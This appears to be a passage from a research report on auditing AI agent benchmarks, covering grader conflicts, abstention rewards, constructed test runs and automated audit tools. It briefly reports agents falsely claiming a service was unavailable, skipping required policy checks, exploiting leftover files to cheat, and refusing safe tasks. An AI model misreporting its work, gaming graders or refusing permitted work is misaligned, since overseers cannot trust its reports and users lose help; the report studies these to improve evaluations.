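The two Claude models' reluctance to act on the safe tasks does not fit a general tendency to proceed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this a second, opposite form of compliance bias, but a term that covers both proceeding too often and refusing too often no longer predicts anything. An earlier version of the paper, *What Benchmarks Don't Measure* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), defined compliance bias as a disposition that agents develop in training. The later version defines it as an incentive, which is easier to defend because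 it does not depend on what models have learned.

Scores can also shape models without serving as a training reward. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by their effect on benchmark scores, which puts methods that reduce guessing at a disadvantage. Their safeguard experiment shows that this incentive exists but does not measure how often developers follow it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and scored below an older model. In several studies that Kalai and colleagues cite, training on human feedback reduced false statements, so not all of its effects promote overconfidence.

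### Experiments that reward abstention

Experiments on rewards for abstaining provide more direct evidence that training can change how often a model guesses. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained with automatically checked answers and an extra reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward affected the balance between answering and abstaining, as the threshold rule predicts.

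*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that does not fix one threshold during training. The model states a confidence p with each answer, and the system withholds the answer if p is below whatever threshold the user needs. With v = 1 for a correct answer and v = 0 for a wrong one, one version of the reward is

R = v − (p − v)²

A correct answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. The model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives a theorem for adjusting confidence rewards so that designers can choose the threshold below which abstaining is better.

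These rewards work only if the grader marks correct answers as correct. Suppose developers add a reward of 0.5 for stopping in the refund task but leave the 40-dollar refund as the reference. A guess that matches the reference still earns 1, so guessing has a higher expected reward than stopping whenever the agent thinks the reference is more than 50% likely to be a refund. An agent trained on many such tasks may be nearly certain of that. It would then learn to predict the grader accurately while still breaking the shop's policy.

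None of these experiments trains an agent on tasks whose grader contradicts its instructions, so the size of that effect remains unmeasured. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with the faulty reference answers and one with corrected ones. They would then give both copies new tasks with missing information and sound graders, and count how often each copy proceeded without the missing information.

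## Auditing the instructions, reference answers and grader code

An auditor can find many conflicts between the instructions and the grader before any agent attempts the tasks, because the material to check exists once the benchmark is written. The set of permitted outcomes, P, depends on the instructions and on what the agent can find out, while the set of accepted outcomes, G, depends on the reference answer and the grader's code.

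### A five-step procedure

The steps below combine checks from several published audits.

1. List every clause that tells the agent to stop, ask, refuse or escalate. Search the policy, the request, the tool descriptions and any prompt that the scaffold adds. In the AssistantBench case above, the benchmark and the scaffold gave different instructions for abstaining.
2. For each task, establish whether each clause applies, using only what the agent can find out. This includes anything that a permitted tool call would return or that the simulated customer would reveal if asked.
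3. Write down the permitted outcomes, including what the agent must tell the customer.
4. Read the grader's code and note what evidence it receives, what it checks and what it ignores.
5. Run the grader on constructed runs whose correct grades follow from step 3.

The auditor should finish step 3 before looking at the reference answer. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that benchmark creators fixate on their own solution and assume its unstated choices are obvious. An auditor who reads the reference answer first could easily do the same.

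Step 4 can reveal a defect without running anything. In RuleArena NBA, models judge whether basketball transactions break league rules, and one metric checks whether a response cites the right rules. Xiao and Cai compared the rules named in the reference annotations with the 55 that the grader can recognise, and found nine that it can't. As a result, no response can get full marks on this metric in 46 of the 216 cases. The grade for the final verdict is separate and unaffected.

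In the refund example, steps 1 to 3 permit only one outcome, which is to refund nothing and report the missing date. Step 4 reveals the conflict, because the grader requires a 40-dollar refund. In step 5, the auditor checks that they have read the code correctly.

### Five constructed runs

The auditor writes these five runs by hand or with a short script:

- The reference solution carries out the stored answer.
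- The empty run makes no tool calls and sends no messages.
- The always-abstaining run looks nothing up and sends the same message on every task: "I don't have the information I need, so I have changed nothing."
- The obedient stop reads the order, finds the date field empty, tells the customer that the date is missing and refunds nothing.
- The plausible guess reads the order, assumes that it is recent and refunds 40 dollars.

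The table shows the grades that six possible graders would give for the refund task. The stored answer is the refund in the first row, and in the other rows it is a stop in whatever form the grader expects.

| The grader requires | Reference solution | Empty run | Always abstains | Obedient stop | Plausible guess | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-dollar refund in the database | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Total conflict: the reference answer breaks the policy |
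| An unchanged database | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | False acceptance of doing nothing |
| An unchanged database and any message | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | False acceptance of abstaining without checking |
| An unchanged database and the exact message "N/A" | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | False rejection: only one form of abstention counts |
| Either a 40-dollar refund or an unchanged database | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | False acceptance: the grader does not enforce the stop clause |
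| An unchanged database, a lookup of the order and a message that the order date is missing | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | None found |

If the reference solution fails, the auditor can put little trust in the other grades until they know why. The grader's checks may not match the reference solution, or the test environment may be broken.

The patterns have these meanings only when the stop clause applies. If the record had a recent date, the first row would not indicate a defect, so the auditor needs the results of steps 2 and 3 to interpret the table.

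### Near-misses and equivalents

Five runs catch only coarse defects. *Veritas* describes two more kinds of constructed run. A near-miss is slightly wrong and must fail, for example because it omits one step or changes one argument. An equivalent differs harmlessly from the reference solution, for example by making an extra read-only call, and must pass. In the refund task, a near-miss could look up the order and then tell the customer that the order is too old. An equivalent could look up the order twice before stopping correctly.

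*Veritas* built such runs automatically from the reference actions of 146 τ² airline and banking tasks. On 89 tasks, the grader graded every run correctly. On another 33, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and it rejected an average of 53% of each task's near-misses. The remaining 24 were airline tasks whose correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so the empty run passed the database comparison. The grader did not reject an equivalent run on any task.

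An earlier version of the τ banking grader could fail a correct run over an unnecessary but harmless lookup, because the database it compared included a log of lookups. Xiao and Cai reproduced the fault by replaying one task's reference actions and adding a request for the customer's list of accounts. The run failed under the old version and passed under the repaired one.

LegalBench's tax questions show why an auditor needs to test a grader with more than the reference answers. When Xiao and Cai submitted those answers to the benchmark's own grader, it rejected only the four zeros. The grader also deletes decimal points, but the reference answers didn't reveal this fault because they were whole numbers. Other answers did reveal it. The grader accepted "259487" but rejected the equivalent "$259,487.00", and it accepted "$2,594.87", which is about a hundred times too small.

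The constructed runs also need testing. *Veritas* deleted checks from the grader one at a time and required each deletion to change the grade of at least one run. If no grade changes, the runs don't test the deleted check. *Veritas* also ran the grader three times to catch grades that vary by chance.

### Four tests for a policy clause

Steps 1 to 3 assume that each clause has a clear meaning. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao checked this assumption for the τ² policies by applying four tests to every clause. A clause that fails any of them is a candidate loophole.

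| Test | Question | Example from the airline policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the clause cover this situation? | The policy forbids booking a delayed flight but does not state whether a customer can cancel one |
| Boundary | Does the clause settle the edge cases? | It is unclear whether a customer must provide a payment method for a change that costs nothing |
| Composition | If several clauses apply, do they fit together in only one way? | It is unclear whether upgrading the cabin also changes the baggage allowance |
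| Assumption | Does the clause depend on something unstated? | The agent must transfer requests it cannot handle, which might or might not include requests that the policy forbids |

The last example determines whether an agent should refuse or escalate. An auditor who lists the stop clauses but misses the ambiguity might put only refusal or only escalation in P.

The refund policy in the constructed example also has two gaps. It doesn't specify whether an order placed exactly 30 days ago qualifies (the boundary test), or whether the agent may rely on a date that the customer supplies but the record does not confirm (the assumption test). Neither gap matters in the original task, because the customer doesn't remember the date. If the customer did supply one, the refund would depend on whether the agent may rely on it.

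The same applies to real policies, since none of the four airline examples in the table affects an existing task. A clause test identifies unclear text, and step 2 shows whether any task depends on it. Unclear clauses are still worth fixing because a later task may depend on them.

### Identical inputs with different labels

Without interpreting the policy, the auditor can also group all records whose visible inputs match exactly and look for groups with different reference answers. Xiao and Cai found the two inconsistent groups in ShARC this way.

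Xiao and Cai ran the same search on PolicyGuardBench, where a model reads a policy and a summary of a web agent's actions and judges whether the actions violated the policy. They found many more conflicts there, with 279 groups of records that had conflicting labels, covering 780 of the 59,997 records. In one group, the policy requires the user's confirmation before the agent clicks a "Products" link when the risk is high. Two records in the group list the same 18 lines of actions and the same page details, but only one is labelled a violation.

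A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can't match both labels. If a group has v records labelled "violation" and n labelled "no violation", the model must disagree with at least the smaller number. Over all groups, the minimum is

minimum disagreements = Σ min(v, n)

The test split of the benchmark's "strict" release has 60 conflicting groups with 143 records, and any model will be marked wrong on at least 61 of those records. The best possible score is therefore 11,484 out of 11,545, or about 99.5%. The conflicts can't explain a low score, but they could matter when comparing two strong models whose scores are less than half a percentage point apart.

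The figure of 61 is a lower bound because a model reaches it only by choosing the more common label in every group and matching every other label in the split. A model that chooses the less common label in any unevenly split group disagrees more often, even if that label is correct. The search also misses conflicts between inputs that describe the same case in different words, and labels that are consistent but wrong.

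The bound doesn't mean that 61 labels are wrong. A summary may have left out a detail that distinguished two runs, so both labels could have been correct for the original runs. Xiao and Cai therefore propose no replacement labels. They also could not confirm that the published evaluation used exactly these input fields.

The maintainers had created the strict release to fix a different problem, the 592 trajectories that appeared in both the training and test data. They divided the records again so that no trajectory was in both, but left the labels unchanged. The number of conflicting groups within the test split rose from 22 to 60. One likely reason is that the new division kept records with the same trajectory together, while the old one had sometimes separated them.

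The search is harder when agents use tools. Two tasks can begin with the same message but have different correct outcomes because their databases differ, so the auditor must also compare everything the agent could learn from the tools and the simulated customer.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Benchmark builders can also work through the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues used to assess τ-bench. It has separate items for task validity and for grading.

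The grading items are the most relevant to abstention. Reference answers are often empty when a task should end in a refusal, and τ-bench failed two items for this reason. The auditor should try the empty run on the tasks these two items identify.

The checklist has no separate outcome for abstention, so builders who use it still need the first three steps above to find tasks where the policy requires the agent to stop but the reference answer requires it to act.

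### BenchGuard: a language model as auditor

Reading every task this way takes a long time, and Tu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of the work. Their tool, BenchGuard, gives a model the task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment configuration. In a single call, the model compares them, merges findings that one fix would resolve, and reports each defect with the lines of code that support it. The model also estimates the probability that each defect is real, and BenchGuard discards findings below 0.3. Simple programmed checks run alongside the model.

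BenchGuard sorts defects into four categories. The first two examples come from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks.

- Instruction defects are missing, contradictory or impossible requirements. One task told the agent to analyse one heart-recording file, while the reference solution read a different one.
- Evaluation defects are faults in the grader. One task asked for molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grader searched for drug names.
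- Ground-truth defects are errors in the reference solution, such as a wrong formula or the wrong data.
- Environment defects include missing packages, wrong file paths and insufficient resources.

Tu and colleagues found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. Seven were in the instructions, four in the reference solutions and one in a grader. Given only the four parts, individual models found seven to ten of the 12, and five models together found 11. These figures measure recall only against the defects found in the researchers' own audits, so they don't account for any that those audits missed.

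BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test. Domain experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues and counted the ones that BenchGuard identified exactly.

| Auditing model | Issues found (of 24) | Findings on all 50 tasks | Findings on revised tasks that exactly match an expert issue (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
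| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 | 38.7 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | 23.3 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | 33.3 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | 47.1 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | 23.3 | $3.64 |
| All five together | 20 | 383 | – | $14.38 |

Together, the five models found 83% of the issues, compared with 54% for the best single model. Their 383 findings include many duplicates, so there is more to read than with one model. Keeping only the issues that at least three models found would shorten the list, but would also reduce the number of issues found from 20 to 11.

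The match rates in the table don't measure precision, the share of findings that are real defects, because an unmatched finding may be a false alarm or a defect that the experts missed. In one task, for example, the reference program silently removed two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models reported this, but the experts had not revised it. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 unmatched findings and judged 24 to be strong possible inconsistencies. Removing duplicates left five distinct groups. Most of the other findings were scoring warnings, debatable scientific choices or minor clarifications.

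The audit took less than 12 minutes and sorting the unmatched findings took under an hour, so little time is lost even if most findings turn out to be unimportant. But these results may not carry over to conflicts about whether an agent should abstain. Of the 24 expert issues, 21 were details missing from the instructions, such as which statistical method to use. BenchGuard also excludes open-ended conversational agents and agents that take irreversible real-world actions, such as making purchases, and Tu and colleagues leave interactive tool use to future work. They have therefore not tested BenchGuard on benchmarks like τ-bench, where a policy may require the agent to refuse or escalate.

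### Confirming a defect by running a counterexample

*Veritas* applies a stricter standard, counting a suspected defect as confirmed only after the grader has given a constructed solution the wrong grade. The audit mainly covered Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark in which each task has its own grading program. It examined the graders of 82 tasks, about 43,000 lines of code.

A language model read each grader, identified where the grader's decision changes, and reported suspected defects. It produced 723 findings, of which 715 cited code that existed. A second model then saw only the finding and the code and tried to refute it, with any doubt counting as a refutation. This left 158 findings. The team could run counterexamples for 70, and 36 behaved as predicted. These 36 confirmed findings affect 27 of the 82 tasks.

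Only two of the other 34 tests contradicted the model. Another 31 were inconclusive because the benchmark's own reference solution did not get full marks in the team's environment, and one counterexample failed to run. The count of 27 tasks may therefore be too low. Including findings that survived the second model but lack a confirming test raises it to 62, though some of those may be false alarms.

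Most of the surviving findings (91) concern graders that are too lenient, while 29 concern graders that are too strict. One lenient grader for a data-processing task compares five totals and gives full marks even if the solution assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another searches an analysis script for five text patterns without running it, so a solution with random survival times passes. One overly strict grader gives zero to standard syntax for SLURM, a program that schedules computing jobs.

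Someone still has to judge whether a solution constructed as a counterexample is really wrong. *Veritas* automatically altered correct Terminal-Bench solutions, for instance by deleting part of a script or multiplying a number by 1.1. The graders accepted 44 of the 133 altered solutions, but only ten of these, on six tasks, were false acceptances. The other 34 still met every requirement of the task. In some of them, the alteration had removed only a line that printed a message.

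Running the grader is especially important if it is a judging model, because reading its prompt doesn't show how it will behave. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, has one judge for all 500 tasks. *Veritas* gave this judge identical input twice, and its verdict changed on 72 tasks. The judge also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its prompt allows numbers to differ by up to 5%, but it rejected answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted answers that were 6% off on 40.

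### Errors that replay cannot expose

Replaying the reference solution shows only that the grader accepts it. If the stored answer and the grader share a mistake, the replay succeeds without revealing it, as in the first row of the refund table.

OpenExempt, the benchmark on debtors' property, has this problem because its program applies each exemption only once. Xiao and Cai reran the program on 300 test records and reproduced every published answer, including the inconsistent ones. They exposed the error by having the program apply the same exemption a second time, which protected additional value for 84 of the 124 combinations of asset and exemption they checked in the hardest set of tasks. This shows that the program stopped too early under the benchmark's own annotations, but it doesn't show that every annotation is legally correct.

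RuleArena Tax's own code contained evidence of errors in its reference answers. The program that calculated the final tax omitted the zero rule described earlier, but a second program, which analysed the individual rules, included it. Comparing two programs that should agree can therefore reveal an error that rerunning either one would not.

An auditor can also have a reference program list every answer it can derive. One program in DeonticBench correctly confirms that a couple owes $7,208 in tax. When Xiao and Cai had it list every amount, it returned $7,208, $5,820 and $964 for the same tax return. The program omitted the lower income limits of some tax brackets, so several brackets applied at once. The benchmark's question has a yes-or-no answer, so grading doesn't reveal the other two amounts.

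These comparisons don't help if the auditor has misread the policy. An auditor who wrongly believes that the refund policy lets the agent estimate a missing date will label the guess as correct, and the total conflict will look like a sound task. A second auditor can reduce this risk by deriving P without seeing the first auditor's answer.

### False alarms and how the studies checked for them

An auditing model can also report defects that don't exist. In the audit of Agents' Last Exam, the second model rejected 565 of the first model's findings. It rejected 83% of these for criticising an intended feature or exaggerating a problem, and only 4% for misreading the code or inventing numbers. Any doubt counted against a finding, so some of the rejected findings may have been real. *Veritas* also tested the auditing model on one correct grader and one with a planted defect. The model reported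 nothing on the first and found the defect in the second, but two graders are too few to estimate an error rate.

Xiao and Cai describe false alarms caused by misreading the question. One ConditionalQA record asks whether an applicant can request permission to appeal to a tribunal, and the reference answer is "yes". They kept that answer because the question asks only whether the applicant may make the request, not whether it will succeed. The policy's deadlines and procedural requirements could suggest that an unconditional "yes" is wrong. An auditor listing stop clauses could make a similar mistake by treating a condition on an action as a ban.

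To limit such errors, Xiao and Cai tied every finding to a specific version of the benchmark and required a complete example, its effect on the grade, and either a control case or a trace through the source. Their readings of the policies are less secure because language models helped with the comparisons and no legal or tax expert reviewed them. Most of the models that reviewed findings were given the proposed defect, which may have influenced their judgments. For 24 ConditionalQA cases, however, three models reviewed the material without access to the labels or one another's answers. Because Xiao and Cai chose which cases to inspect, the audit doesn't provide an overall error rate for the nine benchmarks.

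The strongest outside check of Tu and colleagues' findings was on ScienceAgentBench, whose creators confirmed the defects. On BIXBench, a language model matched BenchGuard's findings to the experts' revisions, and the researchers then checked by hand every exact match behind the reported 83%. They also audited 200 tasks from ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild programs, and reported 114 likely defects in 45 of them. The maintainers have confirmed only some of these defects, so Tu and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

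In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao used AI tools to suggest which clauses were ambiguous but classified the loopholes himself. One of his decision rules counts a task as affected if the reference answer requires two calls in a fixed order, the policy does not require that order, and a single call reaches an equivalent final state. The rules also exclude failures caused by the simulated customer or by an agent's unrelated mistake. Applying those exclusions requires records of the runs.

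## Auditing with records of agent runs

A trajectory records what happened in a run, including each tool's output and the agent's stated reason for stopping, while the benchmark's files define only what should happen. An auditor needs the trajectory to distinguish an agent that stopped because a date was missing from one that stopped because its tool calls kept failing, since both leave the database unchanged.

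A trajectory stored with its grading results can also explain a score of zero. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, GPT-5 failed all four trials of Task 29, the switch from LaGuardia to JFK, although the grader gave full credit each time for what the agent told the customer. The failures therefore came from the bookings, so an auditor should check those.

### Choosing which runs to read

Cao's audit had 1,968 runs, too many to read closely. Four patterns can help an auditor choose which ones to read, but each also occurs on sound tasks.

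| Pattern | How a conflict could cause it | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No model passes the task | The grader rejects every permitted outcome | The task is hard, or a tool is broken |
| A stronger model does worse than a weaker one | The stronger model follows a clause that the weaker one overlooks | Chance, or a specific weakness of the stronger model |
| One model's results vary between trials | The model reads an ambiguous clause in different ways | The task is moderately hard, or the simulated customer behaves differently |
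| A failed run ends with a stated reason for stopping | The agent obeyed a clause that the grader ignores | The reason is false, or the agent gave up too early |

Failures on a single task can have more than one cause. No model passed Task 27 in 12 trials. Its compensation clause is disputed, but three of the failures followed repeated tool errors.

Chance can produce the second pattern when each model has only four trials. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of passing any trial of a task. The probability that the model that is stronger overall fails all four trials while the weaker one passes at least three is 1/16 × 5/16, or about 2%. Across 50 such tasks, an auditor should expect about one such result even if every task is sound.

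Variance depends on the model as well as the task. On the seven loophole tasks, Mistral's average variance was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for GPT-5 and 0.09 for Kimi. Low variance doesn't rule out a conflict, because an agent that always follows the instructions fails every trial when they conflict completely with the grading criteria.

For conflicts about abstention, an agent's stated reason for stopping is the most useful of the four signals because it gives the auditor a specific clause or missing fact to check. The other three only identify a task that may have a problem.

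### Three criteria for a failed run

Cao attributes a failure to a policy loophole if it meets three criteria:

1. The agent relied on a specific clause of the policy.
2. The clause is ambiguous, or silent about the situation.
3. A competent human agent could defend the same decision.

One of GPT-5's runs on Task 2 shows how the criteria apply. The customer qualifies for compensation through both his gold membership and his insurance, so the only question is whether he can have a certificate without changing or cancelling his delayed flight. GPT-5 withheld the certificate, which the reference answer grants.

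The run meets the first criterion because GPT-5 cited the condition in the compensation clause as its reason. On Cao's reading, it also meets the second because the wording supports both a strict and a lenient interpretation. It meets the third because the clause permits a certificate but does not require one.

Kimi's four failures on this task do not meet the first criterion, because none of those runs reached the question of compensation.

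### Detecting a flat contradiction

The second criterion excludes conflicts in which the policy is clear. In the refund example, the obedient agent relied on a specific clause and made a defensible decision, but the clause is unambiguous, so the run is not evidence of a loophole. Cao's exclusion rule classifies such tasks as annotation conflicts.

An auditor looking for contradictions should make that rule the main test. The second and third criteria then become:

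- The clause clearly applied, given what the agent could find out.
- The clause required the agent's decision and forbade the reference answer.

An auditor can use the trajectory to help establish whether the clause applied, and the policy and reference answer to determine the rest. The refund run meets both conditions. GPT-5's run on Task 2 would also meet them if, as other reviewers believe, the compensation clause clearly requires a change or cancellation. The grader was wrong to fail GPT-5's run however the clause is read, so an auditor can reject the grade before deciding whether the cause was a loophole or a contradiction.

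### Was the missing information available?

An agent may claim that something is unavailable without checking. *Verify by Doing*, which pairs an agent with an evaluator that uses tools to inspect the agent's work, includes two such cases from AutomationBench, a set of office workflow tasks.

In one case, the agent had to email people who attended a webinar and update their customer records. It sent the emails but did not update the records, and claimed that the record service was unavailable. It had not tested the service, but the evaluator accepted the claim. In the next round, another attempt updated the records. The evaluator queried the saved state of both attempts and found the required record only in the later one.

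In the other case, agents failed to read a contact spreadsheet in two attempts and sent none of the required emails. The evaluator retrieved the rows with a different operation, and that operation then became part of a standing check on claims that a resource is unavailable. The agents could have continued in both cases, so failing them was fair.

An auditor who repeats this check should use only the tools and permissions the agent had, and should remember that a service working now may have been down during the run. The auditor should also read the evidence carefully. In a finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for the report's business date and chose a failing output over a correct one. An auditor could make the same mistake with the refund task by treating the time of the record's last edit as the order date.

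An auditor should check that the agent had access to a rule before counting its omission against the agent. If the rule was in the agent's prompt, the agent had it. If it was in a searchable document, as in τ³'s banking domain, the auditor should confirm that a permitted search would have returned it. If it was only in the annotator's notes or the grader's code, the agent could not have known it, and the omission results from a defect in the benchmark.

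### Automated auditing with and without runs

A language model can also read the runs. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which uses Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent that opens a benchmark's files and runs commands. In static mode, the agent reads the instructions, reference answer and grading code, which costs about $0.60 per task on average. In trajectory mode, it also reads recorded runs and their test results.

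Both modes use the same rubric, which sorts defects by whether they are in the instructions, environment or evaluation. The model judges severity by estimating whether most of five hypothetical competent developers would pass if given only the instructions.

| Severity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 (none) | The instructions are sufficient and the tests are fair, even if the task is hard |
| 1 (minor) | A competent developer could work out what the tests expect, but only with deliberate effort |
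| 2 (major) | No amount of expertise would reveal what the tests expect |

The refund task should score 2, since five careful clerks would all stop and all fail.

Wang and colleagues ran the static audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major defect in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major defects ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. The audit found no major defects in the 114 tasks from τ²'s telecom domain. It did not include the airline and shop domains, so it doesn't show whether ABA would find the policy conflicts that human reviewers found there.

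Across eight benchmarks, trajectory mode reported major defects in more tasks than static mode did, by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Static mode rated only 53% of trajectory mode's major defects as major. Some problems, such as an environment that has changed since the task was written, appeared only in the runs.

A model that sees a failed run might blame the task for the agent's mistake. To check for this, Wang and colleagues compared the flags with the results and found that trajectory mode also flagged tasks that agents had passed. On most of the benchmarks, the share of tasks that were both passed and flagged was about as large as in static mode, or larger. The model was therefore not simply flagging failures, but seeing a failure could still make it more likely to report a defect. A stronger check would be to audit the same runs with the test results hidden.

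The best evidence that ABA finds real defects comes from Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had independently fixed 21 issues. Trajectory mode identified 14 of them exactly and three partly. One of the four it missed was a set of leftover files that let agents cheat, which can cause false acceptance.

Human reviewers also checked samples of the findings.

| Sample | Findings | Fully confirmed (%) | At least partly confirmed (%) |
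|---|---|---|---|
| Static mode, major | 56 | 73 | 91 |
| Static mode, minor | 30 | 63 | 83 |
| Trajectory mode, major | 25 | 92 | 96 |

The trajectory findings all came from SWE-bench Verified, while the static ones came from 12 benchmarks, so the table doesn't prove that reading runs makes the audit more precise. None of the 12 belongs to the safety or medical groups, where ABA reported the highest rates of major defects. The overall figure of 25.7% is therefore the tool's estimate, which people have only partly checked.

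### Passing runs that skipped a check

A run can reach the right final state even though the agent skipped a check. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to cancel a reservation and claims to have booked it that morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking date. The claim is true, so the database matches the reference and the run passes.

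Their method finds such near-misses in four steps:

1. Find each tool call that changed the database.
2. Run a program that tests whether the policy allowed the call, and note which lookups the program makes. A language model writes these programs from the policy in advance.
3. Search the earlier part of the trajectory for the same lookups, or for others that return the same information.
4. Count a near-miss if the agent never obtained a piece of information that the program needed.

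Rabinovich and colleagues added two missing lookup tools to the τ² airline domain so that agents could make every check, then tested six models on a corrected version of its 50 tasks, with four trials per task. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of the successful runs that changed the database included a near-miss. The best version of the search perfectly matched one researcher's hand annotations of about 400 runs, but another version raised many false alarms.

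A near-miss is a false acceptance only if the instructions required the check. If the policy lets agents rely on what customers say, the cancellation was permitted. But relying on customers can be costly. In τ²'s Task 5, Mistral twice accepted a false claim of gold membership and offered compensation.

The search starts from changes to the database, so it misses cases where an agent refuses a request without checking anything. An auditor could extend the search by running the program for the action the agent refused, then searching for the same lookups.

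### Does reading only failures miss half the problem?

An audit limited to failed runs can find false rejections but not false acceptances, because a falsely accepted run has passed. The near-miss results suggest that this is a serious gap. Correcting only false rejections also biases the results, since it can raise scores but never lower them. Reading only failed runs is enough to learn whether the grader wrongly failed agents that followed the task instructions, but not to estimate how accurate the scores are.

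Cao's analysis of the policy text partly avoids the problem because it does not depend on results. It identified the loophole in Task 5, which the models passed in nine of 12 trials. To estimate how often a grader passes runs it should fail, an auditor also has to read a random sample of passing runs. If a share f of these are false acceptances, the chance that a sample of n contains none is

(1 − f)^n

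If f is 10%, a sample of 29 has a more than 95% chance of including at least one. If f is 1%, the auditor needs a sample of 299 for the same chance.

Finding rare false acceptances therefore requires a targeted search. A good place to start is with tasks where one run stopped and failed while another acted and passed. In the refund example, reading both runs would reveal the false rejection and the false acceptance.

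### Who decides, and how to measure agreement

Usually, very few people make the final judgment about a run. Cao classified the loopholes alone, and a single researcher annotated the runs for *Near-Miss*, so neither study can report agreement between reviewers. Wang and colleagues report how often reviewers confirmed ABA's findings, but not how often two reviewers agreed or whether reviewers could see the agents' scores. These reviewers also judged defects that ABA had already described, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

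One rejected finding shows why reviewers should record their reasons. A task in Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, told agents to prefer official sources. According to ABA, the grader accepted for one entry only a link to a user's personal copy of a code repository, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail, which would be a total conflict. The human reviewer disagreed, but Wang and colleagues don't explain why, so a reader cannot tell whether ABA or the reviewer was right.

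Reviewers who know that a run failed may look harder for the agent's mistake. A safer procedure is to give two reviewers a mix of passing and failing runs with the grades and reference answers hidden. Each reviewer independently decides whether the instructions permitted the outcome, cites the relevant clause, and only then sees the grade. The task's designer can explain what the policy was meant to say but should not have the deciding vote, because the agent saw only the written policy.

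Simple percentage agreement can mislead when conflicts are rare. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 failed runs. They both blame the agent in 86 and both find a conflict in four. In the other ten, each finds a conflict in five that the other does not. They agree on 90% of runs, but on only four of the 14 that either of them called a conflict. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

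κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned the same number of labels at random. Here each reviewer finds a conflict in 9% of runs, so p_e = 0.91² + 0.09² = 0.836, and κ = (0.90 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no more than chance.

A third reviewer can settle disagreements, but the auditor should keep the original judgments. If two competent people read the same clause and defend opposite decisions, their disagreement is evidence that the policy has a loophole.

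## Repairing a conflict and scoring abstention

A benchmark's maintainers can repair a conflict by changing the instructions, the reference answer, the grader or the set of tasks. Their choice determines whether evaluators can compare old scores with new ones. If the repaired benchmark gives credit for abstaining, it needs a safeguard against agents that always abstain.

### Five possible repairs

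| Repair | Effect on comparability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the reference answer | Evaluators can rescore saved runs | Entering zero on line 22 in RuleArena Tax |
| Correct the grader | Evaluators can rescore saved runs that contain the evidence the new grader needs | Keeping the decimal point in LegalBench's tax answers |
| Accept several outcomes | Evaluators can rescore saved runs, and scores can only rise | The lists of action sequences in τ-Bench Verified |
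| Change the instructions or the available information | Agents have to repeat every task that contains the change | SOP-Bench's new rule on referral abuse |
| Exclude the task | Saved results remain usable, but cover fewer tasks | Princeton's 26-task airline set |

Accepting several outcomes suits a policy loophole but not a total conflict, because the grader would go on accepting the forbidden outcome.

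Excluding a task avoids argument about its correct answer, but a smaller benchmark gives noisier scores. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error of a single run is about 7 percentage points over 50 tasks and 10 over 26. Exclusion can also remove tasks that test restraint. In some of the tasks Princeton excluded, the reference answer was to cancel a flight in violation of the policy, so the right response was probably to refuse. Correcting the reference answers would have kept these tasks as tests of refusal. Publishing results for both versions, as Princeton does, lets readers see the effect of the exclusion.

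### Which repairs allow rescoring?

Xiao and Cai published their audit evidence and revised data as BAR (Benchmark Audit and Revision). BAR distinguishes between corrections that allow rescoring, changes that need new responses, and unresolved cases.

Rescoring is valid if the policy, question and case facts stay the same and support the correction. In one ConditionalQA question, for example, a worker asks who can accompany her to a grievance meeting, other than a colleague or her trade union representative. The reference answer lists both anyway, along with a family member and a Citizens Advice Bureau worker. Removing the colleague and the representative corrects the answer without changing the question.

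Models have to respond again if a repair gives them new information or a new goal. For example, RuleArena Airline is ambiguous about how to allocate baggage. Telling models to minimise the cost would resolve the ambiguity, but models that answered earlier did not have that goal.

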